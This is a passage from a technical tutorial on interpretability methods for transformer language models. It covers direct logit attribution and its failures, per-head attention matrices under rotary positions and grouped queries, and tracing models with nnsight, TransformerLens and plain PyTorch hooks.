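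MLP neurons can also offset the removal of a head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the neuron that did most to offset one head's removal compensated for at least 10 percent of the head's contribution to the logit in over 40 percent of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neurons involved varied with the text, and no neuron was among the ten with the largest offsetting effect on more than 16 percent of the tokens tested.

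The name "self-repair" can lead students to think that the model has a backup plan. Rushing and Nanda write that they assumed this at first, but later concluded that the part due to LayerNorm seems to be a side effect of the arithmetic. They concluded that other cases might be too, because an ablation can give the model internal values that no text would produce.

### A head with large credits and little effect

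*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem of erasure, in which later heads remove what an earlier head wrote. Janiak and colleagues studied a four-layer model with eight heads per layer and a residual stream of width 512. They used the projection ratio, `(stream · output) / (output · output)`, to measure how much of a head's output remained in the stream at each layer. A ratio of 1 means all of the output remains, and 0 means none is left along that direction.

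The ratio for the output of head 2 in the first layer stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention (layer 2, counting from zero), where its median fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 percent of the output. Hiding the early head's output from the values those heads read kept the ratio at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on reading that output.

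The credits include both the writing and the erasing. Janiak and colleagues measured contributions to the difference between the model's top two predictions across 30 samples of training text, comparing the early head's contribution with that of the part that erased it. The correlation was -0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of the early head's apparent contribution on average. A student who looked only at the largest positive credits would see the early head and miss the cancellation.

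The researchers then wrote four prompts on which the early head received a large credit. One ended "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly preferred " bottom" to " top". When they replaced the head's input with text from 300 unrelated samples, its credit for " bottom" barely changed. The same replacement severely changed the results for the heads with the highest credits on these prompts.

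This shows that the early head wasn't using the prompt to choose " bottom". A constant output could still affect the logit, so the separate evidence of erasure is needed to show that the head's net effect is small. Janiak and colleagues also chose words whose unembedding columns matched the head's output, and studied only one head in one small model. Their example shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in larger models.

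### What exact attribution costs

If the final LayerNorm always divided by the same number, a component's credit would equal the effect of subtracting its output from the final vector. Heimersheim (2024) modified GPT-2 small to work this way in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. He replaced each LayerNorm's calculated divisor with a fixed average, one group of LayerNorms at a time, and trained the model after each replacement until its loss recovered. The final loss on the web text used for training was 3.014, compared with 2.989 for a copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of extra training.

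Baroni and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and added a training penalty that kept the sizes of residual vectors similar across positions. On web text, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.067 for the small model and 0.025 for the largest. In the small model without LayerNorm, the discrepancy between credit and direct effect was zero, because the two formulas are identical when the divisor is fixed. The discrepancy was 58 percent in a copy that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms, so the training alone hadn't reduced it.

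The exact credits describe the new model, which differs from the original in important ways. In GPT-2 Medium, the size of the vector at the first position normally grows to about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between roughly 300 and 500. The new model's predictions were also more confident. The researchers tested three entropy neurons, and replacing any of them with its average value raised the original model's loss but had no measurable effect on the new model's. Removing LayerNorm makes the credits accurate partly because it removes effects that the credits did not account for, such as these neurons' influence on the scale.

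Fixing the divisor also does nothing about erasure or about later layers that respond to an ablation.

### What the sum leaves out

The credits at " of" include only vectors that the model added at that position, so they leave out the token rows for "Eiffel" and " Tower" and anything an MLP wrote at those positions. Suppose an MLP at " Tower" retrieves the information that the tower is in Paris, and a head later copies it to " of". The head gets all the credit, even though the MLP retrieved the information. In the earlier activation patching example, too, the early patches that mattered were at the second subject, a position that the final sum leaves out.

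A component at the right position can also be essential but get no credit. For example, an early head might write a signal that is orthogonal to every relevant unembedding column but that a later head needs to find the answer. Removing the early head would ruin the prediction. Erasure causes the opposite error, in which a component with almost no effect gets a lot of credit.

The terms in the residual stream sum aren't independent, because each later component computes its output from a stream that already contains the outputs of earlier ones. The sum contains what every component wrote in one run, so subtracting a component's term doesn't predict what the model would output if it ran again without that component.

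Loftus and colleagues teach their students the algebra by moving the unembedding inside the sum, and conclude that at any point in the residual stream "we can see what's happening in logit space". A student can calculate logits at any point, but treating them as the model's provisional prediction assumes that a direction means the same thing in an early layer as at the end. The unreadable early layers of Llama 2 and the erased head are both evidence against that assumption.

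### Using credits as a first step

The main argument for direct logit attribution is that it takes very little compute. One forward pass gives the credits of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, while ablating them one at a time takes 144 more. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less damaging than it looks when the aim is to find the important components, because a few matter far more than the rest and would still stand out if repair hid part of their effect. They also warn that heads near the cut-off could be misclassified. Their argument is about ablation measurements, but a similar one supports using credits to decide what to test first.

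Correcting for the frozen scale costs little more. A student can subtract a component from the final vector and apply the last two steps again:

```python
final = cache["blocks.11.hook_resid_post"][:, -1:]
part = cache["blocks.11.hook_mlp_out"][:, -1:]

before = model.unembed(model.ln_final(final))
after = model.unembed(model.ln_final(final - part))
effect = (before - after)[0, 0, model.to_single_token(" Paris")]
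```

Baroni and colleagues made this comparison for heads. The table shows how it relates to the other two calculations, with B as the last component of the two-part example.

| Calculation | What responds to the removal | Loss from removing B | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Nothing | 0.5 | A dot product |
| Subtraction from the final vector | The final LayerNorm | 0.125 | One normalisation and unembedding |
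| Zero ablation | Everything after B | 0.125 | A run of the model |

The last two rows agree only because the final LayerNorm is the only thing that comes after B. For an earlier component, ablation could give a different answer. Rushing and Nanda suggest keeping LayerNorm's scale fixed during ablations, or avoiding zero ablation, to keep the model's internal values closer to normal. With a fixed scale, removing B again reduces the result by 0.5. Ablating with a fixed scale can detect responses from later heads and MLPs, but it can't show whether fixing the scale was a good approximation.

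Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and also using activation patching. A head that always boosts " bottom" will look important on prompts where " bottom" is right, but its credit should average out when the answers vary. Patching only the components with the highest credits would miss those that act through later layers, so a student also needs to patch other layers and positions.

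Students can practise on the last MLP in GPT-2 small. Before running the code above, they can predict whether `effect` will match the MLP's credit and whether it will match the result of setting `blocks.11.hook_mlp_out` to zero. It must match the ablation, up to rounding, because only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding follow that MLP. It will match the credit only if removing the MLP leaves the scale unchanged or if the other components' credits sum to zero. For the MLP in block 10, `effect` can differ even from the ablation result, because ablating that MLP can change the outputs of every part of block 11.

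## What do separate matrices for each attention head make visible?

In TransformerLens, every attention head has its own query, key, value and output matrix. The published GPT-2 weights store these matrices in larger arrays, which the library splits. The split is exact, and it lets a student see that a layer adds its heads' outputs together, and that where a head attends is separate from what information it moves. The student may also infer that one fixed matrix determines where each head attends, which is true of GPT-2 but not of most current models.

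### Cutting up the fused matrix

In the 768 by 2,304 matrix that Hugging Face's GPT-2 code stores for each attention layer, the first 768 columns produce the queries, the next 768 the keys and the last 768 the values. Within each third, every head has 64 neighbouring columns. To get the matrices of head 8 in the first block, a student would write:

```python
fused = hf_model.transformer.h[0].attn.c_attn.weight
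W_Q_8 = fused[:, 512:576]
W_K_8 = fused[:, 1280:1344]
W_V_8 = fused[:, 2048:2112]
```

In HookedTransformer, the query matrix is `model.W_Q[0, 8]`. Its numbers match the slice only if the student loads the model without weight processing. The slicing rule is also specific to GPT-2. Pythia also fuses its matrices but keeps each head's query, key and value weights together, so the same rule would return the wrong numbers.

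TransformerBridge wraps the Hugging Face model but runs GPT-2's attention step in TransformerLens code. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026), the bridge splits the fused matrix into three linear layers and then computes the scores, softmax and averages with its own code. That code doesn't call the fused layer, so a function attached to `attn.qkv.hook_out` would apparently never run, even though the page on the bridge's structure lists that hook for GPT-2.

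### Why the heads' outputs add up

Textbooks usually say that an attention layer concatenates its heads' outputs and multiplies the result by an output matrix. In GPT-2 small, this means joining twelve vectors of 64 numbers into one of 768 and multiplying it by a 768 × 768 matrix. A student could easily think the output matrix mixes the heads in some complicated way.

Suppose a model of width 2 has two heads, each with one internal number, and these numbers are 3 and 5. The output matrix has the rows `(1, 0)` and `(2, -1)`. Multiplying `(3, 5)` by this matrix gives `(13, -5)`. But the first head's number only ever multiplies the first row, which gives `(3, 0)`, and the second head's number only multiplies the second row, which gives `(10, -5)`. The sum is again `(13, -5)`. For GPT-2, the same argument gives

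`[z_0, z_1, ..., z_11] W_O = z_0 W_O[0] + z_1 W_O[1] + ... + z_11 W_O[11]`

where `W_O[h]` is the block of 64 rows that belongs to head `h`.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use this identity in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to describe attention heads as independent and additive. The TransformerLens source code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) contains both forms, and HookedTransformer explicitly sums the heads' outputs only if the user turns on `hook_result`. The layer's output bias is not part of any head.

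Heads in the same layer are independent in the sense that they can't read each other's output, but training can still divide a job between them. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head might have a weight of zero for some token because another head already attends to that token and does the same thing with it.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

Let `x_j` be the normalised vector that a head reads at position `j`, and let `a_ij` be the attention weight that position `i` gives to it. Leaving out biases, the head's output at position `i` is

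`sum_j a_ij (x_j W_V) W_O = sum_j a_ij x_j (W_V W_O)`

Nothing non-linear happens between the value matrix and the output matrix, so a student can multiply them once and get a single 768 by 768 matrix. This is the output-value matrix, and it decides what the head moves from a position it attends to. The attention scores simplify in a similar way:

`score_ij = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / 8 = x_i (W_Q W_K^T) x_j^T / 8`

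The product `W_Q W_K^T` is the query-key matrix, which decides where the head looks.

The split has a consequence that a student can check. The current token affects how much a head attends to an earlier token, but not what that earlier token contributes per unit of attention. Elhage and colleagues found mistakes caused by this limit in models with one attention layer and no MLPs. Suppose a head has learned that after "keep", the word "in" often leads to "mind" and "at" often leads to "bay". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it moves from "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. Whatever values its two matrices have, a head that does this also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

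The separation applies only within a head, because what an early head moves changes what later heads read, and so where they look. Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once to record all its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns fixed. In their simplified models, which have no MLPs or LayerNorm, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. In GPT-2, with the patterns fixed, each head's output is linear in the normalised vectors it reads, apart from biases, but the model as a whole is not linear.

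In a model with biases, the query-key matrix doesn't fully determine a head's attention scores. The class documentation in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.abstract_attention* says that this matrix "purely" determines the result, but GPT-2 has a query bias `b_Q`, which adds `b_Q · (x_j W_K)` to the dot product. This term depends on the earlier token and not on the current one. The bias may therefore make a head attend to the same kind of token from every position, and a student who examined only the matrix wouldn't find the reason.

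### Why the products mean more than their factors

In GPT-2, a head's query-key and value-output products are each 768 by 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because the head's query, key and value vectors have only 64 entries each. A head can therefore move information from at most 64 directions of the vector at a source position, leaving out the other 704. Twelve heads with different value matrices can together cover all 768 directions.

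Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors doesn't change their product (see the section on weight processing). In GPT-2 this matrix is 64 by 64, so 4,096 of the 98,304 degrees of freedom in a pair of factors make no difference to the model.

The products don't have this freedom. If someone changes a head's output-value matrix, there is some input vector for which the head writes something else. (GPT-2 has one small exception, because LayerNorm removes the all-ones direction before the head reads its input.)

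TransformerLens has a class called `FactoredMatrix`, which stores two factors but behaves like their product. For head 8 in layer 0, `model.blocks[0].attn.OV[8]` returns the output-value matrix and `QK[8]` returns the query-key matrix, both as `FactoredMatrix` objects. A student can compute either matrix's singular values without deciding which factors to study.

Keeping the matrices factored also saves memory. To find which next tokens a head would favour if it attended to each possible token, a student multiplies the embedding, the head's output-value matrix and the unembedding, ignoring LayerNorm's division and every other layer. The result has an entry for each pair of tokens, or about 2.5 billion in GPT-2, which would take 10 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, compared with 26 megabytes for the two factors.

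*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* represents vectors as columns, so its query-key matrix is `W_Q^T W_K`. TransformerLens represents them as rows, and its code for `QK` correctly returns `W_Q W_K^T`, but the documentation above that code still gives the paper's formula. If a student applies that formula to the library's arrays, it runs without an error but gives a 64 by 64 matrix that is not the query-key matrix.

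Even the right matrix doesn't show a student what a head attends to. Softmax only compares scores for the same current token, so large entries in different rows aren't comparable, and Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalise them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Their method splits the space that queries and keys share into human-interpretable low-rank parts.

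Output-value connections seem easier to interpret than query-key ones. The blog post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* found this to be generally true in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders to look for connections between features without running the model. This is one person's reading of one layer, but a query-key entry is harder to describe because it involves two features at different positions.

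### With rotary positions, the matrix depends on distance

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, so position is part of `x` and one query-key matrix handles both content and position. Llama, Pythia and many other models use rotary positions instead. They divide the numbers in each query and key into pairs, and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If `R_i` is the rotation for position `i`, the dot product becomes

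`(x_i W_Q R_i) · (x_j W_K R_j) = x_i W_Q R_i R_j^T W_K^T x_j^T`

Rotating forward by `i` steps and back by `j` steps is the same as rotating by `i - j` steps. The head therefore has a different query-key matrix for each distance `d = i - j`:

`W_QK(d) = W_Q R_d W_K^T`

A context of 8,192 tokens therefore gives each head 8,192 matrices. They all come from the same two factors, and each still has rank at most the head's width.

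The differences between them can be large. In TransformerLens's code, the fastest pair usually turns by one radian per token. If a query and a key both have `(1, 0)` in that pair before rotation, the pair adds 1 to their dot product when the tokens are at the same position, 0.54 when they are one token apart, -0.42 at two and -0.99 at three. So the same content can raise a score at one distance and lower it at another. The slowest pair in a 64-number rotation with the standard base of 10,000 takes about 47,000 tokens to turn fully, so it hardly changes between neighbouring tokens.

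The `QK` property in HookedTransformer leaves out the rotation, so for Pythia it returns `W_QK(0)`, the matrix for a token attending to itself. This can be a fair approximation for nearby tokens if a head relies on its slow pairs, but not if it relies on fast ones. `hook_q` and `hook_k` also hold the values before rotation, so a student who multiplies them to reproduce Pythia's attention scores will get the right numbers only where a token attends to itself. `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k` hold the rotated values.

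In TransformerBridge, `attn.q.hook_out` and `attn.k.hook_out` are the outputs of the query and key projections before rotation. The page on the bridge's structure lists no hook for the rotated values, but a student can read the finished scores at `hook_attn_scores`. The older name `hook_pos_embed` can mislead because its meaning depends on the model. In GPT-2, it is a vector that the model adds to the residual stream. For a model without a position table, the alias list in TransformerLens's bridge code maps the name to the output of the rotary module. That output holds the sines and cosines for the rotations, and the model never adds them to the stream.

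This is consistent with the work of Elhage and colleagues, who left position out of their equations because there were several competing methods and including them would have complicated the mathematics. According to a 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, rotary positions make the linear map depend on where the tokens are. In *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, Franco looks for one fixed form that still works for heads with biases and rotary positions. Any such form has to include position in the vectors it multiplies, so these can't be the plain residual vectors that a student reads from the cache.

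Some models rotate only part of each query and key. GPT-J, for example, rotates 64 of the 256 numbers in each. Its query-key matrix is therefore the sum of a fixed part and a part that depends on the distance between tokens, and the GPT-2 picture of one fixed matrix per head is correct for the fixed part.

Rotary positions also give the query and key matrices some of the meaning they lacked in GPT-2. Each pair of numbers in a query rotates at its own speed, so mixing a fast pair with a slow one would change the attention scores. A change to the queries and keys leaves the scores the same only if it rotates or rescales each pair separately, with the keys compensating for any rescaling. For a fully rotated head of width 64, this reduces the freedom to change the two matrices without affecting the scores from 4,096 dimensions to 64. A student who learned from GPT-2 that a query's entries are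 arbitrary would be mostly wrong about Llama, where it makes sense to ask which pairs a head uses. The value and output matrices are still as arbitrary as in GPT-2.

### With grouped queries, heads share keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share the same keys and values. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, explains that this reduces the number of keys and values a model has to store and fetch when generating text. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer, so four query heads share each key-value head.

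HookedTransformer presents shared matrices as if every head had its own copy. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) shows that the 3.x class stores eight key matrices privately as `_W_K`. When the user requests `W_K`, the class repeats each matrix four times and returns 32. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*, which documents a version before 3.0, describes the same behaviour. This lets code written for GPT-2 run on Llama, and each head's matrix products are still correct, although for queries and keys this holds only when both are at the same position.

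But the shape of the array makes the heads look more independent than they are. Query heads 20 to 23 all read their values through key-value head 5. Four separate value matrices of width 128 could read up to 512 directions of the source vector, but these four heads can read only 128 between them. The whole layer can move information from at most 1,024 of the residual stream's 4,096 directions. A student who multiplied 32 heads by 128 would get 4,096 and wrongly conclude that the layer can read everything. A student who compared the heads' key matrices would find groups of four identical matrices, and could mistake this design decision for something the model learned.

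The copies can also make an edit fail without an error. In GPT-2, this code removes the key weights of head 5:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    model.blocks[0].attn.W_K[5] = 0
```

In Llama, it changes a temporary copy and leaves the model as it was.

By default, the hooks follow the stored weights rather than the copies. In Llama 3.1 8B, `hook_v` has eight heads, while `hook_z` has 32. A function that sets head 5 of `hook_v` to zero removes the values used by query heads 20 to 23. After calling `set_ungroup_grouped_query_attention(True)`, a student gets 32 heads in `hook_v` and can edit the values of a single query head. This is a legitimate experiment, but no change to the model's value weights could produce the same effect.

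TransformerBridge also repeats the shared keys and values during the forward pass, after the hooks on the projections. It is less clear what it returns for `W_K`. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the shape is the same as before, with one entry for each head, and a routine in the bridge code that builds these arrays uses the number of query heads even for keys and values. A student should check the shape on a grouped model and compare a few neighbouring heads before relying on `W_K`.

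A more serious problem affects models on the bridge that have both a fused matrix and grouped queries. `set_use_attn_in(True)` is meant to give each head its own copy of the input. With 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, the code makes 32 copies and then uses the first eight for the keys and values. Editing copy 5 changes the query of head 5, but also the keys and values used by heads 20 to 23. Head 5's own keys and values come from copy 1. The coverage report shows that the project's tests never ran this line.

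### What still holds for Llama

Additivity still holds after both changes, because each of Llama's 32 query heads still has its own block of the output matrix. It also holds in part for OLMo 2, which normalises an attention layer's output before adding it to the stream. The heads' outputs are still summed first, and each head's contribution is then divided by the same number.

Students can also still separate where a head attends from what information it moves. Rotary position embeddings act only on queries and keys, so they drop out of the calculation if a student freezes the attention patterns. Each head's output-value matrix is the same at every distance between tokens. Sharing a value matrix limits what a group of heads can read, but each head still has its own attention pattern and writes through its own output block.

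In models with rotary position embeddings, a head has no single query-key matrix, which affects measurements that rely on one. `all_composition_scores` in TransformerLens uses the weights to estimate how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head wrote, through its queries, keys or values. The fixed matrices are all a student needs for values, but for queries and keys, a score based on the unrotated product describes only a token attending to itself. Such a score is a poor guide to an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by finding the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one. That token is often many positions back, and the induction head's keys read what another head wrote there.

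For a rotary model, `QK` currently returns the query-key matrix for distance zero without a warning, in an object that looks the same as the one for GPT-2. The library could make it clear that the matrix depends on distance by requiring users to specify one when they ask for it.

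## What does a student learn by tracing the original model?

nnsight has no `QK` property and no separate matrices for each head. It runs the model's Hugging Face code and lets a student read and change values along the way, which is called tracing. To remove head 8 from GPT-2's first block, a student has to find the point where the twelve heads' averages lie side by side, just before the output matrix:

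```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    model.transformer.h[0].attn.c_proj.input[:, :, 512:576] = 0
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The earlier function `remove_head` made the same edit at `hook_z`. In the nnsight version, the student has to know that `c_proj` is the output matrix and that head 8's values are at positions 512 to 575 of the 768. This teaches them how the original code lays out GPT-2, which TransformerLens hides. They also have to learn how nnsight runs their code, because the indented lines don't run like ordinary Python.

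### How a trace runs

nnsight's first design recorded the operations in the student's tracing block, then ran them together with the model after the block ended. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) calls this record an intervention graph. The graph also records how the operations connect to the model. "Getters" carry values from the model into the student's operations, and "setters" carry results back.

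Inside the block, a variable such as `hidden` was therefore a placeholder. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes these placeholders as virtual tensors that define a computation plan. If a student wrote `hidden * 2`, nnsight recorded a multiplication, but `print` had no number to show yet and an `if` statement had none to test.

Version 0.5 replaced this design. When NDIF (2025) announced the prerelease in June of that year, it said that users could now run any code inside a trace, with "no more proxies" (another word for the placeholders). The README of nnsight 0.6.2 explains the new method, which this example can illustrate:

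```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    early = model.transformer.h[2].output
    model.transformer.h[8].output[:, -1] = early[:, -1]
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

nnsight first copies the text of the block and makes the main program skip it. It then runs the copy in a worker thread, a second line of execution within the same program. The thread gets as far as `h[2].output` and waits. Meanwhile the model starts its forward pass, and when block 2 finishes, a PyTorch hook hands its output to the thread. The thread stores it, moves to the next line and waits for block 8. When block 8 finishes, the thread overwrites the vector at the last position, and block 9 reads the edited version. The edit removes everything that blocks 3 to 8 added to the residual stream at " of".

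In this design `early` is a real tensor as soon as the thread has it, so `print` and `if` work normally. Orchestra Research's guide to nnsight, written for AI coding agents, requires version 0.5.0 or later but still gives the outdated description of a trace as collecting operations into a computation graph. A student who learned from it would have no reason to try printing the value, which is the easiest way to debug a trace.

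### Order, saving and loops

The thread can only wait for values that the model has yet to compute. If the student asks for block 8 and then block 2, block 2 has already finished by the second request. The troubleshooting table in the 0.6.2 README lists an `OutOfOrderError` for this mistake, although another passage gives the result as a deadlock. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* applies the rule within a block too, so a student must request the attention layer's output before the MLP's.

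nnsight's rule that code must read blocks in the order they run comes partly from the transformer itself. Block 8's output can't change block 2's in the same forward pass, because the model computes block 2 first. The 2024 design forbade only that kind of backward influence, so its definition allowed two independent readings to appear in either order. Since version 0.5, even independent readings have to follow the model's order. A student who reads block 8 first and gets an error could wrongly conclude that reading block 8 affects block 2, when the error comes from the library's ordering rule.

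Gradients make this more confusing, because PyTorch computes them from the last layer back to the first. The student still has to request the activation during the forward pass, before the logits, and can request its gradient only afterwards.

When the tracing block ends, nnsight discards every value that the student hasn't marked with `.save()`. Since the marked value is the real tensor, not a copy, zeroing it in place later in the trace should zero the saved result too. The student can keep the original value by saving a `.clone()` of it before the edit.

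Loops over generated tokens have another trap:

```python
with model.generate(prompt, max_new_tokens=5) as tracer:
    chosen = nnsight.save([])
    for i in tracer.iter[:]:
        scores = model.output.logits[0, -1]
        chosen.append(scores.argmax())
    count = nnsight.save(len(chosen))
```

The last line never runs. After five tokens the loop waits for a sixth, which never comes, and nnsight ends the trace with the thread still waiting. If the student then uses `count`, Python reports that the name doesn't exist. If an earlier notebook cell had already defined `count`, there would be no error, and the student would read the old number.

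The README of nnsight 0.8.4 recommends a bounded range, `tracer.iter[:5]`, so that the code after the loop can run. This should help only if the model produces five tokens. If it stops after three, the loop would still be waiting for the fourth.

A trace can also run several prompts in one forward pass, with a worker thread for each. The threads must take turns as the pass proceeds. In the 0.6.2 README's example, the first thread finishes at the output head, while the second edits the token embeddings, which the model computes at the start of the same pass. The example's comment that the second thread runs after the first completes therefore can't be literally true. A student who believed it might try to build the second prompt's embeddings from the first prompt's logits, which would need two passes.

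### One logit lens in three versions

In nnsight 0.8.4, a student can apply the logit lens to GPT-2's residual stream after block 5 like this:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(prompt):
    hidden = model.transformer.h[5].output
    normed = model.transformer.ln_f(hidden)
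    lens_logits = model.lm_head(normed)[0, -1].save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(lens_logits.argmax(-1)))
```

`hidden` has 768 numbers for each of the ten tokens. The next two lines call the model's own final LayerNorm and output head early. The forward pass then continues with block 6 and uses both modules again at the end on the real final vector.

The code would also run without the `ln_f` line, but the result would be wrong. The width-4 example from the section on weight processing had the residual vector `(1, 2, 3, 6)`. Suppose the unembedding column is `(1, -1, 0, 4)` for one token and `(0, 2, 1, 1)` for another. With LayerNorm, the two logits are 0.60 and 1.73, so the second token scores higher. Without it, they are 23 and 13, so the first token does.

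In TransformerLens, the student runs the whole model first and does the rest afterwards:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt, prepend_bos=False)

normed = model.ln_final(cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"])
lens_logits = model.unembed(normed)[0, -1]
```

The probabilities agree with nnsight's up to rounding, though the logits differ by a constant because HookedTransformer centers the unembedding by default. Forgetting `ln_final` has a smaller effect here. The width-4 logits come out as 2 and 1.5, apart from an equal shift in both. The wrong token still gets the higher logit, but only the division is missing, because weight processing has already handled the rest of LayerNorm. In the original model, the student has to handle all of LayerNorm in one place.

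A plain PyTorch hook needs no interpretability library:

```python
stored = {}

def store(module, inputs, output):
    stored["hidden"] = output

handle = hf_model.transformer.h[5].register_forward_hook(store)
hf_model(**tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt"))
handle.remove()

normed = hf_model.transformer.ln_f(stored["hidden"])
lens_logits = hf_model.lm_head(normed)[0, -1]
```

The student can see every part of the mechanism here, including the removal of the hook, but the code is no longer written in the order it runs. `store` comes first on the page but runs in the middle of the `hf_model(...)` call. In an nnsight trace, the lines appear in the order in which the model reaches the values, which is a good reason to accept the ordering rule. In TransformerLens, the order of lookups doesn't matter because the cache is already complete.

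Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues make a similar comparison using an edit to Llama 3.1 8B. They set three MLP neurons in one layer to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", which makes the model produce a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes six lines with a PyTorch hook and three with nnsight. nnsight saves more lines as a student reads or changes more places in the model, because each place would otherwise need its own hook function.

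nnsight can also stop the model early. Calling `tracer.stop()` after the lens has its logits skips blocks 6 to 11, and NDIF's guide says that this often makes work on the middle layers of large models two to five times faster. Students can use it to test themselves. Anyone who expects it to change `hidden` hasn't yet understood that later blocks can't affect earlier ones.

### What the original code gives a student

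Printing the model shows every module it contains and how the modules nest. With nnsight, a student can also look inside a module. For example, `print(model.transformer.h[0].attn.source)` displays the attention code with a label for each operation, such as `self_c_proj_0` for the multiplication by the output matrix. The student can read or edit the value at any label, whereas HookedTransformer exposes such values only where a developer has placed a hook point.

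nnsight also gives students access to models too large for their own computers. With `remote=True`, it sends the experiment to NDIF, which keeps copies of large models loaded and shares them between users. The student's machine needs only the model's structure, not its weights. In the 2024 tests, for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, running activation patching on NDIF was faster than loading and running the model on the researchers' own hardware.

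Remote access to larger models could correct a bias in what students see. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers from an existing survey. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent. GPT-2 is the usual teaching example partly because it fits on a laptop. With remote access, a student can check whether something they learned from GPT-2 also holds in Llama 3.1 405B, which the NDIF team offered to early testers.

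When a trace runs remotely, `.save()` also determines which values are sent back over the network. A student who saves the residual stream after each of the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B for a 1,000-token text has to download 262 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, but finding the predicted token on the server and saving only that reduces the download to a single integer.

Students can use only the models that NDIF hosts, and they can't change the shared weights. The 2024 paper also relied on the intervention graph to argue that sharing a model is safe. The paper criticises Garcon, the in-house Anthropic tool that inspired TransformerLens, for running users' arbitrary code, which makes it unsafe for several people to share one copy of a model. nnsight has run ordinary Python inside traces since version 0.5, so something other than the graph now has to make sharing safe.

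Speed is a weaker reason to choose nnsight for local work. In the same tests, which predate TransformerBridge, Llama 3.1 8B took 20.6 seconds to load in TransformerLens and 6.0 in nnsight. The researchers attribute the difference to the weight conversion in TransformerLens. Once the model was loaded, activation patching took a third of a second in both. The paper describes patching times as comparable for all three models tested, but its figures for GPT-2 XL are 0.205 seconds in TransformerLens and 0.073 in nnsight.

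### When `output` changed type

A student who traces the original code is also affected when that code changes. In older versions of Hugging Face's Transformers library, a Llama block returned a tuple (a Python container) whose first item was the residual stream, so interpretability code used `output[0]` to get it. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that Llama and Qwen blocks have returned the tensor directly since version 4.54, and that this change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

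The errors were silent because `[0]` is valid on both tuples and tensors. On a tuple, it selects the residual stream for all prompts, while on a tensor it selects only the first prompt's. The effect depends on the rest of the student's line of code.

| Code | If the block returns a tuple | If the block returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Zeroes the vectors of every prompt | Zeroes those of the first prompt only |
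| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | Zeroes the last token's vector in every prompt | Zeroes the last entry of every token's vector in the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0` | Zeroes the last token's vector in every prompt | Stops with an error |

With a single prompt, the first line does the same thing in both cases, so a student could test it successfully and later get wrong results with a batch. The second line is worse, because it was meant to erase everything at one token and now changes only one of the 4,096 numbers at each token. The student would probably conclude that the layer hardly matters at that token.

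GPT-2's blocks have since changed as well. They return tuples according to the nnsight 0.6.2 README and plain tensors according to the 0.8.4 README, probably because of a later Transformers release. If a student left an outdated `[0]` after `h[5].output` in the logit-lens example, the `[0, -1]` at the end would select one number instead of 50,257 scores. The index of the highest score would then always be 0, which is the token "!" in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the code would print "!" for every prompt and layer.

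This change didn't affect HookedTransformer users because HookedTransformer's forward pass doesn't call Hugging Face's blocks. The change didn't alter what Llama computes, so even a student who knew the architecture perfectly could have been misled. One line printing the shape of a value before using it would have exposed the problem.

### nnterp: one set of names for the original models

Dumas wrote nnterp, a small library built on nnsight, to provide TransformerLens's uniform names without reimplementing the models. It renames the modules of each supported architecture and keeps the original names available. In GPT-2, `transformer.h` becomes `layers` and `transformer.ln_f` becomes `ln_final`. In nnterp, `layers_output[5]` always returns the residual stream as a tensor, whatever type the underlying block returns.

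The table compares the names a student needs for the logit lens. The names in the first two rows leave out the model object, `model`, so the full name of the first entry is `model.transformer.h[5].output`.

| Library and model | Stream after block 5 | Final normalisation | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight, GPT-2 | `transformer.h[5].output` | `transformer.ln_f` | `lm_head` |
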